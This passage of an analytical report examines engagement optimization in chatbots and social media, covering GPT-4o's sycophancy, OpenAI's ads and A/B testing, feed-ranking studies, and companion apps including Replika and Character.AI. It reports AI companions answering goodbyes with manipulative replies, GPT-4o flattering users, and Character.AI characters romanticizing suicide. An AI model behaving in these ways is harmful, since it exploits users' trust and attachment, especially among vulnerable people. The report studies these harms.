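During the August protest, one user asked Altman to treat strong bonds with GPT-4o as "a measure of success". The request had some merit, because people who had tried both models and were willing to pay for the old one knew more about what they wanted than an annotator judging a stranger's conversation. OpenAI also found that some users relied on GPT-4o for creative work and needed time to move that work elsewhere. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a friendly chatbot could help socially isolated or neurodivergent people practice social skills.

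But distress at losing a chatbot shows how much someone depends on it, and people can depend on it in very different ways. One user might have gained the confidence to see friends more often, while another might have stopped seeing them. The second would probably be more upset to lose GPT-4o, since it had become their main company. Johnson said that some users were losing a support system. Before treating their attachment as evidence of the model's value, a developer would need to know how the rest of their lives had changed while they were using it.

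The protests also show how hard it is to weigh complaints. OpenAI removed the flattery in April after its most vocal users said they hated it, then restored GPT-4o in August after vocal users said they missed it. Both groups knew things that the usage figures didn't capture, but neither was a representative sample of users.

### Advertising and competition

In October 2024, Altman called advertising a "last resort" for OpenAI. According to Tubefilter's *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a last resort business model* (2026), he also said ads "somewhat fundamentally misalign" users' incentives with those of the company serving them. On February 9, 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on ChatGPT's free tier and cheapest paid tier.

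Ads change the value of an extra conversation to OpenAI. A subscriber pays the same fee for ten messages as for a thousand, and each additional message uses computing power that OpenAI has to pay for. The company still wants subscribers to find ChatGPT useful enough to renew, but it doesn't need them to use it all day. With ads, each additional conversation is another chance to earn revenue.

Before the test began, OpenAI promised to limit this effect. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) says that ads do not influence answers and that "we do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". OpenAI also keeps ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics, so it earns nothing directly from many conversations where a vulnerable user might come to rely on the chatbot. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in March the company saw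 no impact on its measures of consumer trust.

A team could keep the promise about time spent while trying to increase the number of people who open ChatGPT each day, which was the goal in Turley's memo. Even short daily visits create places for ads.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years at OpenAI, resigned as the ad test began. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that she doesn't object to ads in themselves but has "deep reservations" about the company's strategy, partly because users have confided so much in ChatGPT. *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path* describes her argument that the company was trying to raise its daily user numbers even before ads, probably by making ChatGPT flatter people more. Hitzig attributed this to press reports, so her account doesn't add independent evidence about how OpenAI trains its models. Her argument about incentives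 is stronger. A company can sincerely hold to its principles while ads bring in little, then find that keeping them costs it a lot of money once it depends on ad revenue.

OpenAI announced in August that its ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. By early December the rate had reached $3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). However, this followed the Cyber Monday shopping rush, and the rate before the holidays was $2 billion. OpenAI expects total revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, so ads remain a small part of its business.

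OpenAI faced competitive pressure to increase engagement before ChatGPT had ads. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI on Chatbot Arena, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT. Schechner and colleagues report that his memo called for "better use of user signals" and gave leading Chatbot Arena as an example of what this should achieve. He was asking for more of the kind of data that had contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy, though by then he believed the company had dealt with the worst effects. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) adds that Altman told employees to delay work on advertising. Losing users to Google evidently worried him more than the lack of ad revenue.

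OpenAI also needed growth to pay for up to $1.4 trillion in data center and chip commitments. It missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), and had trouble keeping subscribers. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put weekly users above a billion by August 2026.

### Can A/B tests shape behavior?

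In September 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy Statsig, a company whose software runs A/B tests, for a reported $1.1 billion. OpenAI already used the software, and in *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) it said the purchase would help it "accelerate experimentation". Raji, Statsig's founder, took charge of engineering for ChatGPT.

One could argue that A/B tests are too weak to shape a chatbot's behavior much. A test that decides whether to ship an update supplies one bit of information, a yes or no, while reinforcement learning adjusts a model using scores for a vast number of replies. On this view, training produces the behavior and A/B tests only reject some of the results.

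The April update partly supports this. HH's flattery came from training, and the A/B test only helped OpenAI choose among finished candidates. But by choosing HH, OpenAI exposed hundreds of millions of people to that flattery, so a decision that conveys little information can still have large consequences.

Small choices also add up. Suppose a company builds several candidates in each round, ships the one with the highest engagement and uses it as the starting point for the next round. If flattery tends to accompany engagement, it will increase even though nobody selects for it:

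expected rise in flattery = rounds × r × m × s

Here r is the correlation between flattery and engagement among the candidates, and s, the standard deviation of their flattery, measures how much they differ in it. m is how many standard deviations the best candidate typically lies above the average. The table assumes a modest correlation of 0.3, perfectly accurate tests and twelve rounds.

| Candidates per round | Information per round | m | Rise in flattery after 12 rounds |
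|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.56 | 2.0 × s |
| 5 | 2.3 bits | 1.16 | 4.2 × s |
| 50 | 5.6 bits | 2.25 | 8.1 × s |

Going from 5 candidates to 50 takes ten times as many tests but less than doubles the rise. Doubling the number of rounds doubles it, as long as the candidates vary as much in every round. Cheaper testing may therefore matter most because it lets a company run more rounds. If the candidates barely differ in flattery, s is small and so is the rise. A new reward based on thumbs-up ratings could make s much larger, which is why the effects of training and testing are hard to separate.

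ChatGPT has so many users that OpenAI can choose between versions based on very small differences in test results. By the earlier formula, a test needs 3.84 million users per group to detect a change of a tenth of a percentage point in the share of users who return. With a billion weekly users, OpenAI could run about 130 such tests at once without putting anyone in more than one. An OpenAI employee quoted on Statsig's *Test, launch and optimize your AI products* mentions "hundreds of experiments across hundreds of millions of users". Many of these presumably concern buttons, prices and loading times rather than the model's behavior.

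Candidates are also getting easier to produce. Sequoia Capital, an investor in Statsig, argues in *Statsig and OpenAI* that AI can now generate countless variations, so the hardest part is finding the best one. An offline predictor like Meta's can screen many of them before any live test.

The one-bit argument also fails when a company trains on users' individual choices. An A/B test reduces all its users' reactions to one decision about whether to launch a version. With LUPO, OpenAI used people's choices between pairs of replies to train the model itself, and millions of such choices a day carry far more information than a launch decision.

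Faster testing doesn't have to favor engagement. A company could use the same software to compare how often two versions correct a user's mistake, or to ask users a month later whether the advice helped. But on its sales page, Statsig invites customers to link changes in a model or prompt to their "core growth metrics".

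## What social media showed about ranking by engagement

Social media companies were running A/B tests on huge numbers of people long before ChatGPT. Leaked documents, former employees and outside experiments have since revealed much of what happened when the companies optimized for engagement.

### How ranking works

A feed is the stream of posts people see when they open Facebook, Instagram or Twitter (now X). The simplest order is chronological, with the newest post first. Most large platforms instead predict what each user will do with each post. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, reposting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. The core of such a system is a weighted sum:

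score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × predicted viewing time + …

The posts with the highest scores go to the top. The choice of weights strongly affects the ranking. For example, if a click has a weight of 1 and a minute of viewing has a weight of 0.5, one click adds as much to a post's score as two minutes of viewing.

| | Friend's vacation photos | Insulting political post |
|---|---|---|
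| P(click) | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Predicted viewing time, in minutes | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| P(reply) | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Score if a reply has a weight of 1 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Score if a reply has a weight of 10 | 0.70 | 1.05 |

With the higher weight on replies, the insulting post wins easily, because a furious reply counts as much as a friendly one.

Ranking by engagement makes people use a platform more. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) collected the evidence in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, after a workshop with staff from seven platforms. When Facebook gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2018, their time on the site fell by 3 percent in ten days and was still falling when the test ended. In a longer experiment in 2020, time fell by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram over three months. The regular feeds in these tests also used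 many signals besides predicted engagement, so the declines can't be attributed entirely to removing engagement ranking.

### What users said they wanted

Someone who replies to an insult has engaged with it, but might have preferred not to see it. To find out how often engagement and preference differ, Milli's team studied 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets, with the two feeds mixed in random order.

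The chronological feed is a useful comparison because it reflects users' own choices about whom to follow. Someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets in either feed, so any extra anger in the ranked feed comes from the ranking.

The table shows, in standard deviations, how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one. On a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would put the average ranked tweet above 68 percent of the chronological ones.

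| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | n/a | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | n/a | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The last row is the most important. Participants liked the ranked feed slightly better overall, and it made them a little happier, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed.

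Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each participant from the tweets they had already collected. They scored a tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the top ten of about twenty. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. But nearly all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and readers' opinions of both sides were much the same as after reading Twitter's feed.

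Ranking tweets by what people said they wanted therefore removed those that annoyed them and kept those that pleased them, which resembles the finding by Cheng and colleagues that people rate advice more highly when it takes their side. When the researchers made a small change, breaking ties in favor of less hostile tweets, hostility toward the other side fell sharply, and readers did not see more tweets from their own side. The Twitter results come from a pool of only twenty tweets per person, half of them picked by Twitter's ranking, and from participants who were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. A platform with thousands of posts to choose from might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome.

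### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favor "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family, over passively watching videos. He presented the change as better for people's well-being and said he expected time on the site to fall.

Facebook still had to define "meaningful" by actions it could predict, and it chose ones such as comments and reshares. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that an internal points system had valued a like at 1 point, a plain reshare at 5 and a substantial comment at 30. Facebook's researchers warned that this rewarded divisive posts, since an argument in the comments earned as many points as a friendly conversation.

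Tests found little of the benefit Facebook intended from its new ranking. Cunningham and colleagues cite a Facebook survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in general well-being between users of the new ranking and a group the company had kept on the old one for six months. In another test, the number of people who gave the top satisfaction rating rose by 0.5 percent. Facebook eventually stopped giving extra weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts.

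The change may still have made commercial sense. Workshop participants said that actions requiring effort, such as writing a long comment, predict whether a user will keep coming back better than a quick like does. But Facebook had replaced one engagement proxy with another, and neither distinguished a good conversation from a fight.

### When less use now means more use later

Platforms also score posts for quality, and this score doesn't depend on who is looking. It might reflect whether a headline is clickbait or whether a linked site consists mostly of ads. Pushing low-quality posts down the feed tends to reduce use at first, because many of them get a lot of clicks. Cunningham and colleagues give three cases in which the early and later effects went in opposite directions.

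| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality signals for a test group | Posts seen up about 0.4% after a month | Less activity than other users after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the comparison group after three months |
| YouTube began ranking by watch time as well as clicks | Fewer clicks | Higher retention |

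Platforms typically run a launch test for one or two weeks. If Facebook and YouTube had relied only on such a test, Facebook would have dropped its quality signals and YouTube would have kept promoting tabloid videos.

A likely reason is that users click on clickbait immediately, while their disappointment builds up over many visits. Suppose clickbait raises each user's activity by 0.4 percent but drives away an extra 0.1 percent of users every month. Total use is higher for the first four months, then falls behind, and after two years it is 2 percent lower. That monthly loss is very hard to detect in a two-week test.

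These cases are the best public evidence that retention over months measures something different from engagement over days. But there are only three, from two companies, and a company has more reason to talk about quality improvements that succeeded than about those that permanently drove users away.

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop also asked users questions about individual posts, such as whether a post was worth their time. Few people answer, so the platforms train models to predict what everyone else would have said. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at only about 0.2. Even so, when Facebook used such predictions to rank political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12 percent. Several platforms said at least one of their survey models tracked long-term retention. The paper's abstract lists surveys among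 the signals that can increase retention, but its authors know of no clear public evidence for this.

The wording of the question matters too. Most people give a four or a five on a five-point scale, much as Chai's users gave most replies the top rating. YouTube dealt with this by making most of the answer choices superlatives, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

### Habit and self-control

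People can also keep returning for months to something they would rather use less. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested for this with about 2,000 American smartphone users. They paid one group $2.50 for each hour it cut from its use of social media, web browsers and YouTube. Use fell by 56 minutes a day during the three weeks of payments and was still 19 minutes a day lower over the next three weeks, which suggests that part of the earlier use had been habit.

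Another group received only a tool for setting their own daily limits, with no payment for cutting back. They used the same apps 22 fewer minutes a day over twelve weeks, a drop of 16 percent. People already using their phones exactly as much as they wanted would have had no reason to set a limit. The researchers fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems account for 31 percent of social media use. This figure depends on the model. Kleinberg and colleagues have described the underlying conflict between impulse and reflection more formally.

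Experiments on quitting social media support this, but the benefits they found were small. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections and compared them with people who kept using it. Those who quit gained about an hour a day, and their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, but they knew less about the news. Weeks after they were free to return, they were still using Facebook about a fifth less than the others. Before the experiment, the median user had wanted about $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks, so people did get something from it. In a much larger study around the 2020 election, Allcott and another team found smaller improvements in emotional state, of 0.06 standard deviations for quitting Facebook and 0.04 for quitting Instagram.

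### Null results

In the 2020 experiment that cut time on Facebook and Instagram, Guess and colleagues tested whether replacing engagement ranking with a chronological feed would make people less angry at their political opponents. After up to three months, they found no significant change in how participants felt about the other political side.

The chronological feeds also contained 70 percent more material from untrustworthy sources on Facebook and 20 percent more on Instagram. Platforms' regular feeds combine engagement predictions with quality signals. A chronological feed loses much of the benefit of both, so a company that simply turned ranking off could make its feed worse.

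The null result is consistent with the Twitter study. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt right after reading each tweet, while Guess and colleagues measured general attitudes over weeks or months, by which time brief irritation may have passed. Neither study could measure how ranking affects what people write, because if politicians post more insults when insults get a wide audience, those insults appear in chronological feeds too.

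Well-being is just as hard to shift. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move such broad outcomes by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Detecting even a 0.05 standard deviation difference requires roughly 6,400 people per group. An average can also hide a larger effect on a few people, since a 1 percent change across all users might be a 10 percent change for a tenth of them. For example, diet videos are harmless to most viewers but may harm someone with an eating disorder.

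Narrower questions work better. When Instagram hid like counts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2 percent, although general well-being did not change.

### The 2026 trials

US courts have considered whether companies designed their platforms to keep young people hooked. On March 25, 2026, after nine days of deliberation, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). The plaintiff was a woman who had used social media compulsively as a small child. The jury awarded $6 million, half of it punitive, and held Meta responsible for 70 percent (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies appealed in July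 (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

A New Mexico jury had ruled against Meta a day before the Los Angeles verdict. That case was partly about sexual exploitation and whether Meta had misrepresented its apps' safety, so it is weaker evidence about addictive design. Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* reports that a judge later added $567 million to the jury's $375 million and ordered Meta to protect its youngest users.

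Companies have settled other cases before a jury could decide them. Meta, Snap, YouTube and TikTok all settled with a school district before a trial planned for June, according to Claims Journal (2026). A second Los Angeles trial, over features such as endless scrolling, ended during jury selection this fall when Meta and then Snap settled. Thousands of suits by individuals and school districts were still pending in August, according to the privacy group EPIC.

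The largest settlement came on August 26, eight days into a federal trial in Oakland. Meta agreed to pay 47 states and several territories up to $17.1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Spread over ten years, the maximum comes to $1.71 billion a year, less than 1 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The judge entered the settlement as a binding order the same day, Daily Journal reports.

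*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) lists the terms. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta must stop showing them like counts and offer them a feed without personalized ranking. The defaults probably matter more than the optional feed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document showing that only 0.72 percent of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35 percent left them hidden when that was the default.

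If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit drops to one hour. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that about 30 percent of the money also depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar measures and paying as much between them. Meta has an interest in such a clause because teenagers who reach its limit can otherwise open a rival's app.

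A settlement does not establish that a product caused harm, and the Los Angeles verdict concerned one person. The verdict is compatible with the null results above, since a design can seriously harm some heavy users, particularly children, while having little effect on the average adult.

### From feeds to chatbots

Of these findings, the one about test length applies most directly to chatbots. Meta usually checks the results of A/B tests on its social characters after a week, which is too soon to detect a reversal like the ones Facebook and YouTube saw. Chai may have seen a similar reversal in its chatbot experiments, where the reward model that lengthened conversations most raised 30-day retention least. Habit probably drives some chatbot use too, so long-term retention may include visits that users would rather not make, though the 31 percent estimate is for social media only.

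A feed can only choose among posts that people have already written, but a chatbot composes its reply for one user. Training on engagement can therefore produce flattery about that user's own business plan or marriage, which a feed could not offer. The chatbot may also remember what the user confided in earlier conversations. However, a developer can correct a chatbot's behavior directly, whereas a platform has to wait for millions of people to post differently.

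Chatbots other than companion apps also have an advantage over social media feeds, because people often use them for tasks that end. Someone who asks a chatbot to repair a spreadsheet can tell whether the formula now works, and a developer can measure that. A feed has no end point, which is partly why platforms resorted to counting clicks and minutes.

Users can also tell a chatbot in plain words to be brief or to stop asking questions. Most platforms at the workshop said only a few percent of users use their feed controls, and some participants thought conversational AI might make such controls easier to use.

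Outside researchers will find chatbots harder to study than social media feeds. Milli's team could collect the engagement-ranked and chronological feeds with a browser extension and a request to Twitter, and use the chronological feed as a baseline. To run the same experiment on a chatbot, which has no equivalent of a chronological feed, researchers would need to see private conversations and the replies the model would have given without any training on engagement. Only the developer can produce those replies.

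## How companion apps hold their users, and what it earned them

Companion apps are chatbots built around a continuing relationship with a character. Like social media feeds, they benefit from habit, but they also give users a particular character to come back to.

### What the apps offer

A new user first chooses a character. Replika provides a single companion, whose name, looks and personality the user sets. Character.AI, Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz offer large catalogs of characters, many written by other users. The language model behind a character retains nothing between messages, so the app sends it the character's description and the recent conversation each time the user writes. This keeps the character recognizable from one day to the next.

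The app also saves details, such as a sister's name or the date of a job interview, and adds them to later prompts. Vidler and Middleweek (2026), in *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, argue that closeness to a companion depends on this familiarity, and that people reveal their attachment when something disrupts that familiarity. They collected 14,081 Reddit posts and comments about Replika from 2017 to the start of 2021, before the app used a modern language model. About half contained language such as "I love" or "relationship". That share probably overstates the attachment, because intimate language alone was apparently enough for a post to be included. Posts and comments with such language made up only 4 to 5 percent of the forum's 158,000, but some people were professing love for a fairly crude chatbot years before ChatGPT.

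Many apps also start conversations. A notification in the character's name might ask how the user's interview went, and a user who taps it counts as active that day. Some apps charge for intimacy. Replika, for example, lets people chat for free but has reserved romantic relationships for subscribers. It has also rewarded daily visits with coins, which buy clothes and furniture for the companion's avatar. Someone who quits after a year therefore loses their purchases and a long shared history, and a rival app can't easily replace either.

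### Replies to a goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before they leave, as they would to a friend. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found goodbyes in 23 percent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12 percent of conversations in two newer collections. Longer conversations were more likely to include a goodbye, and more than half of the longest did.

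The researchers then audited six popular apps, with 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a stock goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". These were therefore not the "real farewells" that the paper's abstract describes. Two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply used emotional manipulation to keep the user there.

| App | Showed ads | Sold premium extras | Manipulative replies |
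|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | Yes | 59.0% |
| Talkie | Yes | Yes | 57.0% |
| Replika | No | Yes | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | No | Yes | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | No | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37 percent is the average for the first five apps. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose as well as profit. Flourish's result of zero out of 200 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5 percent, but it shows that a companion app can let people leave. Flourish differs from the other apps in too many ways to say which difference explains its result.

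The characters used six tactics in their manipulative replies. They told users it was too soon to leave, hinted at something users would miss, claimed to need the user, or demanded an answer to a question. In a few role-plays, the character grabbed the user's arm. The rarest tactic, at 3 percent of manipulative replies, was to carry on as if the user had not said goodbye.

De Freitas and colleagues tested the other five in an experiment with 1,161 paid participants, who each talked for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie. The researchers then told them to say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a friendly farewell or a manipulative reply taken from the audit, and participants could leave at once or chat for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from a fictional app and rated, out of 100, their intention to stop using it. The table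 combines the two experiments with the audit.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | n/a | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 15.5% | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Physically restrains the user in role-play | 13.4% | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Presses for an answer | 19.8% | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
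| Objects that it is too soon | 34.2% | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 21.1% | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer than a plain farewell. The most effective was "before you go, I want to say one more thing", after which participants sent about 15 times as many messages as the control group. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, this reply raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100 while enjoyment stayed at about 57, so enjoyment doesn't explain why they stayed. The reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

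Participants angered by a reply also wrote more messages, but they did not stay longer, which suggests that they were mostly telling the chatbot off. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants had written again after a manipulative reply. In 75 percent of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43 percent they answered politely, as if to spare the chatbot's feelings. A usage log would count all of these messages as engagement.

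The last column of the table is the most worrying, because it suggests that users don't always punish manipulation. Possessive and needy replies made people much more inclined to quit. Replies that hinted at something more held people longest and did not have this effect, even though people rated them as more manipulative than a neutral reply. A company that tracked both conversation length and complaints would have good reason to keep using them.

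The experiments have limits, however. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and some may have thought listening to Jessie was part of the task. The strongest tactic added 82 seconds, and nobody measured whether real users came back the next day. If 12 percent of conversations include a goodbye and the app answers every goodbye with that tactic, the average conversation grows by only 0.4 messages. The gain would come largely from heavy users, since they say goodbye most often.

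De Freitas and colleagues write that some platforms actively exploit the moment when users say goodbye, but they also list the origin of these replies as an open question. Two details make deliberate optimization less likely. Chai had published a method for rewarding replies that keep users writing, yet it had the lowest rate of these replies among the five commercial apps (its methods may have changed by the time of the audit). The most common tactic in the apps was also among the least effective in the experiment. Some of the replies may be good role-play, since a character written as a jealous boyfriend will object to a goodbye whether or not anyone has trained it on engagement.

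### Replika removes erotic roleplay

Attachment also makes a companion app hard to change. In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people and the lack of age checks. Around the same time, Luka blocked erotic roleplay for users worldwide, including adults who had paid for a romantic companion. Chatbots that had responded affectionately the day before began rejecting users' advances.

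Users reported something like grief, according to De Freitas and colleagues. An earlier paper by the same three researchers and Noah Castelo calls the change an "identity discontinuity." For these users, the change was more like Luka replacing someone they knew than removing a feature. Facebook's safety researchers found in 2020 that a chatbot could change the subject without becoming less engaging, but their evaluators judged strangers' conversations and had no history with the chatbot.

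In March, Luka restored erotic roleplay for people who had joined before February. This calmed its existing customers, but it makes little sense as protection for vulnerable people. Luka kept the restriction for new users, who had no relationship to lose, and lifted it for the group most likely to include people who already depended on the app. Age checks would have addressed the regulator's concern about children more directly and taken less away from adults.

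### Character.AI and the lawsuits

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked on the LaMDA chatbot at Google before founding Character.AI in 2021. (The farewell study is by a different De Freitas.) In 2023, investors led by the venture capital firm a16z put in $150 million, valuing the company at $1 billion. Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* puts its audience at roughly 20 million monthly users. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the company's legal filings put the figure at about 12 million, at least 2 million of them children, and described use of about two hours a day.

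In October 2024, Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google, which had backed it. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had killed himself earlier that year after months of intimate conversations with the app's characters. Garcia argued that these conversations amounted to grooming and sexual abuse and had caused his death. The app was billed as safe from age 13, but soon after the lawsuit the news site Futurism found characters on it that presented themselves as skilled in suicide prevention and then drew users into role-plays that romanticized suicide (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*). One discouraged a reporter from calling a crisis line.

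More families sued over suicides and self-harm, and state governments began to act. The Kentucky Attorney General alleged in a complaint that the app encouraged suicide and isolation and exposed minors to sexual content. In 2025, about a year after Garcia's lawsuit, the company stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) quotes the company describing these steps as "more conservative than our peers".

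In January 2026 the company settled several of the families' lawsuits, so no jury decided whether the app had caused those deaths. The investigations continued, and chief executive Colin Adams later told the bankruptcy court that 46 states and territories were looking into the company.

### The bankruptcy and the sale

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating while a court oversees its debts or its sale. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million.

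Adams's sworn declaration to the court is the best evidence so far of what heavy companion use costs to serve. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays the figures from the news site 404 Media. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. Subscriptions never brought in more than $2.8 million a month, and at times brought in less than $1 million. The company added advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, but revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month. (PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) says instead that monthly revenue "exceeded" this figure.)

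To save money, the company cut staff, moved to cheaper hardware and replaced its own models with adapted versions of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Its computing costs fell to about $7 million a month in the first eight months of 2026. As of August, it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which it described as an improvement.

*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names two winners of the December 1 auction. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC bid more than $32 million for the app, its brand and its models. Disney bid $20 million for a license to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, reports that $24.7 million of the larger bid was cash. Together, the two bids equal about 5 percent of the company's 2023 valuation. The app's price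 was roughly $3 per monthly adult user.

Neither sale is final. The court scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, and the company expects to close both deals around December 31.

Users' conversations were among the assets for sale. *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026) counts more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the original terms. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that those terms put no privacy limits on the buyer. The judge also made the company reveal who was behind Smirks and Pangs. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) names Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

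Under the final terms, the buyer receives adults' chat histories, so that users can continue with the same characters, but not accounts registered to under-18s or their data. The company says this is not a sale of user data to a data buyer. But the histories contain what users confided over months, which made the characters hard to leave, and they now go to a firm the users did not choose.

### Why the business failed

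One explanation is that safety measures destroyed the business. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that Adams blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", which gives this view some support. He also told the court that the risk of litigation had worried potential investors. Monthly users appear to have fallen from about 20 million to 12 million over a period in which the company barred teenagers from its main feature.

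Users complained about new content filters and intrusive age checks, according to 404 Media. But they also complained about the many ads and a new set of models, which one user called "lobotomized". The company made these changes in the same period and has published no figures that separate their effects. The size of the decline is also uncertain, because the two audience figures come from different sources.

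Much of what Adams listed, including the lawsuits and state investigations, also resulted from alleged harm to children rather than from safety measures. Earlier precautions might have prevented some of those lawsuits and investigations.

The timing is harder to reconcile with this explanation. In 2024, a year before the restriction on teenagers, computing cost nearly five times as much as subscriptions earned in their best month. Adams wrote that the company had struggled with profitability "at all times". Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company itself described the business as unsustainable even without its legal problems.

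The figures for 2026 allow a rough check:

computing ($7.0 million) + pay and benefits ($2.5 million) − best-ever revenue ($5.3 million) = $4.2 million

Even if the company had no legal bills and earned as much every month as in its best, it would still have lost $4.2 million a month. For the restriction on teenagers to explain that loss, teenagers would have had to bring in another $4.2 million a month beyond the cost of serving them. That is most of what the whole app earned in its best month, and teenagers are not an obvious source of subscription income.

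Legal trouble probably affected when Character.AI ran out of money. Many AI companies lose money and survive by raising more, while Meta and Google can subsidize a chatbot with advertising revenue from other products. Character.AI needed new investors, and the lawsuits gave them a reason to stay away. A safer app with the same finances might have lasted longer, perhaps long enough for computing to become affordable.

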